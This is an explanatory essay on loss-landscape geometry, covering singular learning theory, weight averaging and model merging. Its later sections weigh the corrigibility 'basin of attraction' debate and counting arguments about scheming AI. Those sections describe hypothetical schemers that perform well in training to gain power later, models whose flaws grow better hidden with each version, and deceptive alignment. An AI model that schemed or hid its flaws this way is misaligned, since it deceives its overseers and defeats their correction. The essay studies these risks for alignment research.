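Three common arguments assume, often implicitly, that the loss has a single minimum at the bottom of a smooth bowl. If it did, the curvature at the minimum would show how tightly the data fix the weights, the average of two good models would also be good, and a nearly right model would need only a few more small steps. A fourth argument predicts which kind of solution training will find from the number of solutions of each kind, ignoring the landscape between them. All four need correcting when solutions form valleys, are disconnected or are isolated.

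### Measuring complexity by counting parameters

Bayesian statistics gives every weight setting a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The updated distribution is the posterior. To compare models, a Bayesian computes each model's evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all weight settings:

Z = ∫ e^(−N·L(w)) φ(w) dw.

Here N is the number of samples, L(w) is the average negative log-probability of a sample, and φ(w) is the prior, the probability density of w before any data arrive.

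Laplace's method approximates this integral by replacing L near its minimum w* with a quadratic function that has the same curvature. The integrand becomes a bell curve, whose integral has an exact formula. With n weights, and H for the matrix of second derivatives at w*, the result is

−log Z ≈ N·L(w*) + (n/2) log N + ½ log det H − (n/2) log 2π − log φ(w*).

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) keeps only the first two terms and doubles them by convention. It drops the others because they don't grow with N. Before doubling, each parameter adds ½ log N, which is about 3.5 with 1,000 samples.

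The approximation has three premises.

1. Nearly all of the integral comes from the surroundings of one minimum.
2. The loss there curves upwards in every direction.
3. There are enough samples for the quadratic to be accurate wherever the integrand matters.

The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² has zero curvature in one direction at (1, 1), one of its minima. All four entries of H are 1 there, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0 and its determinant is 0. The bell-curve formula divides by the square root of the determinant, so it gives an infinite integral. In effect, it treats the curved valley as straight and infinitely long.

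Including the prior in the quadratic does not really solve the problem. With a prior proportional to e^(−(a² + b²)/2), the total curvature is about 2N across the valley but stays at 2 along it. More data therefore narrow the posterior only across the valley, so the quadratic never becomes accurate along it.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces n/2 with a number that reflects the actual shape of the solutions. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In a bowl with n curved directions, the weights can move about √ε in each direction, so V(ε) shrinks like ε^(n/2). In the two-weight valley only one direction is restricted, so V(ε) shrinks like ε^(1/2). The exponent is the learning coefficient λ, and for large N

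−log Z ≈ N·L(w*) + λ log N,

apart from terms that grow more slowly. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview, Murfet gives a rule for simple cases: if the loss near a point is a sum of d squares, λ is d/2, however many parameters there are. The two-weight loss is a single square, so λ is ½, where BIC uses 1. With 1,000 samples, BIC underestimates the evidence by a factor of about 32.

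Curvature alone does not determine λ. The two programs described earlier both store three copies of an answer. The program that outputs the first copy has loss w₁² and λ = ½. The program that outputs the majority has no curvature in any direction, but its λ is ¾, because the solutions around it form three line segments, while those around the first program fill a square. If the programs are otherwise equal, a Bayesian method with enough data favours the one that outputs the first copy, even though it is more fragile.

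### Weighing several minima against each other

If the solutions are separate, the integral is a sum over regions. A region with loss L_k and learning coefficient λ_k contributes about e^(−N·L_k) × N^(−λ_k), so a region with slightly higher loss can dominate if its λ is lower.

Murfet describes a landscape where the loss rises as a sum of ten squares around the deepest minimum and as a sum of eight around a higher one. Their learning coefficients are 5 and 4. Suppose the losses at the two minima differ by 0.01. Ignoring constant factors such as the prior, the higher minimum has about 37 times as much posterior probability as the deeper one with 100 samples. The two are equally probable at around 650 samples, and with 2,000 samples the deeper minimum is about 240,000 times as probable. The posterior can therefore move abruptly from one region to another as data arrive.

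Reordering a network's hidden neurons gives copies that contribute equally to Z. A network with 100 distinct hidden neurons has 100! such copies, which raise log Z by about 364. BIC omits this increase because it doesn't depend on the number of samples N. For a one-input network of that width, with n = 200 weights and N = 1,000 samples, the omitted increase is about half the size of the BIC term (n/2) log N, which is 691.

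All this concerns Bayesian updating, not gradient descent. Murfet says that nobody has rigorously justified treating training for longer as equivalent to seeing more samples. As evidence that the two are similar, he cites transformers with about three million parameters, in which his group found four or five stages of training, mostly invisible in the loss curve. He considers it an open question whether very large models behave this way.

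*My impression of singular learning theory*, an online post, raises a more basic objection. Computers store weights with limited precision, so there are finitely many settings, and in principle we can count how many compute each function. Simple functions leave many bits free, so more settings compute them. If training visits settings with a probability that depends only on their loss, this count explains a preference for simple functions without assuming smoothness. The post adds that networks still generalize well with lower-precision weights, which would be odd if smoothness were essential.

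One practical reply in the discussion is that the count depends on details of the number format and it is unclear how to compute it, whereas the definition by volume needs only calculus.

Another reply uses a two-weight model with a target of zero and loss a²b². The solutions are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, and they all compute the same function, so we cannot use a count per function to work out where on the lines the weights are likely to be. Near-solutions, however, are concentrated around the point where the lines cross. Suppose both weights lie between −1 and 1, and we count any setting with |ab| ≤ 0.001 as a near-solution. The region where both weights are within 0.1 of zero then contains a tenth of the lines' length but 42 per cent of the near-solutions. If we tighten the threshold to 0.000001, the same region contains 69 per cent.

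The post's author answers that a count shows the same crowding if we treat nearly identical functions as one. That is correct, but the count then depends on how finely we distinguish functions, and λ describes how it changes. This matters in the example with eight and ten squares, where the favoured minimum changes between 100 and 2,000 samples. Counting at several resolutions would give the same information, so the two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests. Neither approach establishes that gradient descent samples settings in the assumed way. When the author used that assumption to derive a good learning rate for language models, the result did not match practice.

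### Averaging two good models

The claim that the average of two good models is good assumes that the straight line between them has no barrier. The line between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has one, and the loss at its midpoint is 0.5. Even when a path of solutions connects two models, their average may be bad, because the path may be curved.

For the two-weight model we can calculate exactly how far averaging the weights differs from averaging the outputs. If the models are (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the slope at the midpoint is the average of the two slopes minus

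¼(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

For (1, 1) and (−1, −1) this is 1, so the averaged model has a slope of 0. For (1, 1) and (1.1, 1/1.1) it is about −0.002, and the midpoint has a loss of less than 0.000003. Averaging works in the second case because the models are close, and halving the distance between them reduces the error in the slope to about a quarter.

This helps explain why shared pretraining is useful. Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same weights and change them relatively little. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, adds that pretraining partly fixes which neuron does what, so copies fine-tuned from the same model need less neuron matching. Companies often average the weights from several fine-tuning runs on one task instead of choosing the best run.

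The same idea extends to different tasks. Practitioners subtract the pretrained weights from each fine-tuned model's weights and add the differences. Crisostomi shows that if fine-tuning consists of a single gradient step on all the data, each difference is the negative gradient of that task's loss times the step size, so their sum equals one gradient step on the sum of the losses. With longer fine-tuning, this is only an approximation, and the error depends on the curvature of the losses.

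Models that start from the same weights can still end up separated by loss barriers. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from the same pretrained weights and found barriers between models that followed different strategies.

Aligning models trained from different starts can help when merging them. Flipping both signs of (−1, −1) turns it into (1, 1) without changing its function, and larger networks also need their neurons reordered. With three or more models, separate pairwise matchings can be inconsistent. If we match A to B, B to C and C back to A, a neuron may not return to its original place. Crisostomi's method avoids this by matching every model to a common arrangement, and it improved accuracy by up to 20 per cent when merging five models. But alignment removes only the part of a loss barrier that comes from symmetry, and only if the matching is good enough.

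The most reliable fix is to average the models' outputs instead of their weights. If the loss is convex in the outputs, the loss of the averaged output is at most the average of the two losses, on both training data and new data. This holds even if the solutions are disconnected or the models have different architectures. However, we have to run both models.

This guarantee covers the loss but not accuracy. Suppose two models answer two questions, each with two possible answers. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 on the first question and 0.10 on the second, while model B gives it 0.10 on the first and 0.51 on the second. Each model gets one question right. Averaging their probabilities gives the correct answer 0.305 on both questions, so the combination gets both wrong, even though its average negative log-probability is lower than either model's (1.19 instead of 1.49).

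### Improving a nearly right hypothesis

Small corrections can turn a nearly right hypothesis into a right one only if there is a route between them on which each small step is an improvement, and if the measure of improvement tracks what we want.

The chain of parity equations from earlier (w₁ = −1, w₁w₂ = 1, w₂w₃ = 1 and so on) shows how the route can be missing. With 1,000 variables, setting all of them to +1 satisfies 999 of the 1,000 equations but gets every variable wrong. Flipping w₁ repairs the first equation and breaks the second, flipping w₂ repairs the second and breaks the third, and only the thousandth flip reduces the number of broken equations. Along the way, flipping the next variable and undoing the last flip both leave one equation broken. A search that chooses between them at random needs about a million flips on average.

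Even if a path of small steps to the correct rule exists, steps that reduce the penalized loss can lead away from that rule. The trained LSTM that miscounts long strings has a much lower penalized loss than the exact counter.

Repairing the argument requires specifying which steps are allowed and which quantity they improve, then showing that allowed steps that improve that quantity lead to the goal. The width theorems do this for the training loss of very wide networks, but not for other goals. This difference matters in a debate about AI alignment.

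### A basin around corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it lets its overseers correct it and helps them do so. Paul Christiano has argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an agent that starts close enough to it will move closer. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he contrasts corrigible agents with ordinary ones, which prefer to build agents that share their preferences, so an error in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent may also misunderstand what its overseer wants, but it knows the overseer would want the misunderstanding reduced, so it helps correct the mistake and builds successors that are more corrigible.

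This basin is different from a basin in a training loss. Suppose a model has visible flaws v, which tests can detect, and hidden flaws h, which matter only in situations that the tests don't cover. Let the training loss be ½v². Gradient descent brings v to zero from any starting point, so the basin is as broad as possible. But it leaves h unchanged because the loss is flat in that direction, so the solutions form a line on which h can have any value.

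Suppose the model helps its developers produce the next version, and each revision multiplies the hidden flaws, h, by k. If h starts at 0.05 and k is 0.8, ten revisions reduce h to about 0.005, as Christiano's argument predicts. If k is 1, h stays at 0.05. If k is 1.2, because the flaws in each version are a little better hidden than those in the last, h grows to 0.31. The training loss is identical in all three cases, so no measurement of its shape can distinguish them.

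The reverse inference also fails. Successive versions of a model could become steadily more corrigible even if their weight settings were isolated from one another, because developers can retrain the model from scratch between versions, which may change every weight.

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Gillen argues that k is unlikely to stay below 1 for the flaws that matter most. Testing and fixing remove the problems that developers can see, but the process stalls once those are gone. A builder who can test a cargo ship only on a lake needs a theory of storms and rust to know whether it will survive ten years at sea. An AI that wants to help is mostly in the same position as its developers, because it too has to guess about conditions that neither has met. Retraining on examples of bad behaviour may also remove the sign of a flaw without removing its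 cause.

A reader asked Gillen why the AI couldn't report flaws as they begin to appear. Gillen agreed that this could work for gradual changes but expects most of the important changes to be abrupt. In the simple model, k would then be below 1 for some flaws but not for others. This is a weaker claim than saying there is no basin.

Gillen considers failure nearly certain. The estimate comes from imagining AI designs that would pass every test and still go wrong later, and Gillen acknowledges that this method could be biased because nobody knows how future systems will work inside. Christiano's argument also relies on reasoning about an agent's motives rather than measurement. Developers could test part of it by planting known flaws in a model, letting it help build its successor, and checking with separate tests whether the flaws had shrunk.

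Another objection is that a basin must be stable in every one of millions of directions, which becomes less likely with each added direction. This argument makes the same mistake as the coin-toss argument about saddles, because it multiplies probabilities as if the directions were independent.

Even during training, a visible basin can be a poor guide to what a network is learning. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* discusses grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later becomes able to answer new ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. They found that the parts for the general method began to form near the start of training, while memorization still produced nearly all of the output. The post concludes that a wide basin around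 an aligned algorithm might not keep a network there, because a different algorithm could develop unnoticed. A commenter objects that if a basin contains only settings with exactly the same algorithm, the network passes through many basins. The disagreement is partly about what "basin" means, and the post treats the extension to large models as speculation.

### Predicting training by counting solutions

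According to Gillen, the case against the corrigibility basin generalizes an argument about scheming. A schemer is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith sets out a three-premise argument he calls the counting argument.

1. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward, because performing well serves all of them.
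2. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward.
3. Other things equal, training is more likely to produce the kind of model that is more numerous.

The conclusion of the counting argument is that we should expect a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so without a reason why training would avoid them, we should give the possibility substantial weight. He admits this is not especially principled, but thinks much of the overall case for expecting schemers depends on some version of it.

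Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument about overfitting, where a network fits its training data but fails on new examples. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the training examples. Almost none of these functions get even half of the other questions right. If training picked one of them uniformly at random, the network would almost never generalize, but trained networks do.

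Networks can fit their training data and still fail on new data, so a lack of bad solutions doesn't explain why ordinary training finds good ones. Belrose and Pope cite Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, did no better than chance on new data, and were often close in parameter space to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

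Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability if we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. They apply the same criticism to the hazy version, since people could once have said that there are many ways to overfit.

In the discussion, several commenters answer that we should count weight settings instead of functions. More settings compute simple functions than complex ones, so this count can predict that networks generalize. Another commenter asks what counting adds once we weight each possibility by its simplicity.

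Experiments on networks with binary weights show how much it matters what we count. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a random walk through the weight settings to estimate how many fit the training data and reach each level of test accuracy. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for a network with 75,958 binary weights on MNIST's handwritten digits. The second column gives the accuracy expected from choosing at random among all functions that fit the training images.

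| Training images | Random fitting function | Typical fitting weight setting | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 28.5 | 58.7 |
| 300 | 10 | 66.6 | 83.2 |
| 600 | 10 | 75.0 | 88.5 |

Counting weight settings predicts far better than counting functions, but gradient descent predicts even better, especially with little data. The gap generally shrinks as the training set grows, but for a deeper network on MNIST it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 percentage points between 300 and 600 images.

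The missing factor is how easily training reaches each solution. The probability that training ends at a given kind of solution is the number of such solutions times the average probability of reaching one. Suppose bad solutions outnumber good ones by 1,000 to 1, but training is 10,000 times as likely to reach any particular good one. Training then finds a good solution in 10 out of 11 runs.

In the binary perceptron, this factor matters more than how many solutions of each kind there are. Nearly all solutions are isolated, but Li and Schoenbach (2026) prove in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* that, at every constraint density, the probability that an online algorithm returns an isolated solution goes to zero as the perceptron grows. An online algorithm here receives the inputs for one weight at a time, across all the patterns, and must fix that weight's sign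 before it sees the inputs for the next. From counting alone, one would expect it to return an isolated solution nearly every time.

Li and Schoenbach consider the last few weights the algorithm sets, taking fewer of them than the isolation distance. Any two ways of setting these weights give nearby outputs, and an isolated solution has no other solution nearby, so only one way can work. The algorithm must therefore choose the only correct sign for each remaining weight without knowing the inputs still to come. Because those inputs could equally well have arrived in any order, Li and Schoenbach can show that a successful algorithm would have to match a simpler procedure, which signs each remaining input as if it were the next to arrive. They then show that this procedure rarely leaves only one correct completion.

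The theorem applies to some algorithms that do find solutions. An online algorithm by Jo and Lee succeeds with high probability at every constraint density below 0.327, and the solutions it finds are almost never isolated.

### What remains of the argument about scheming

The perceptron is a counterexample to the inference from number alone, but it does not show that schemers are unlikely. Training could favour the rarer kind of model, as it does in the perceptron, or it could favour schemers even more than their number would suggest. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a preference for simple patterns could lead training to a misaligned solution even if the data uniquely specify aligned behaviour at the optimum. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers deceptive alignment, which is close to what Carlsmith calls scheming. It rates one route to deceptive alignment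 as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases (which solutions training tends to favour) and how people deploy it.

The comparison with overfitting also has a limit. Good test results are evidence against overfitting because an overfitted network fails on new questions. A schemer would answer those questions well too, because doing so serves its plans. The success of deep learning therefore shows that training doesn't pick functions at random, but it gives much less evidence about why a model performs well.

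Belrose and Pope offer evidence about which solutions training favours. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can escape. They also doubt that trained networks contain a separate goal that could take almost any value. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. A commenter replies that the debate is about AI powerful enough to plan and deceive, so training must already have overcome any bias against those abilities.

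An experiment from the same discussion partly supports both sides. In a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, an agent learned to go right instead of learning to collect the coin. Both goals fitted the training data. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to correct the agent's goal, although countless other goals would still have fitted the data.

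A sound version of Carlsmith's argument would have to compare both how many schemers and non-schemers there are and how likely training is to reach each. Nobody has measured that likelihood for the models in question. The hazy version can still be a reason not to dismiss scheming, but it doesn't provide a probability.

### Isolated solutions are not always out of reach

Some searches can find isolated solutions. Concluding that no search can is the opposite mistake, and it assumes that every search improves gradually and needs good settings nearby to guide it. Gradient descent finds the isolated minimum of a convex loss from any starting point, and Gaussian elimination solves parity equations whose solutions are all far apart. Checking all 2^n settings of a binary perceptron finds every solution, isolated or not, and with 20 weights there are only about a million settings.

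For perceptrons, Gong and colleagues show only that stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated solutions, not that algorithms can never find them. They suggest that finding them reliably takes a running time that grows almost exponentially with the number of weights, but this depends on a conjecture about how well low-degree polynomials represent efficient algorithms in general.

Li and Schoenbach's result also covers partial success and holds even with unlimited computing time. The obstacle is that an online algorithm must commit to each weight before seeing the remaining inputs. The theorem does not cover algorithms that can revise their earlier choices.

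Repeating an algorithm that only sometimes finds an isolated solution is of limited use. Li and Schoenbach point out that there is no obvious efficient way to tell which run succeeded. One pass through the patterns is enough to check that an output is a solution, but showing that it is isolated requires ruling out every other solution that differs from it in up to a fixed fraction of the weights.
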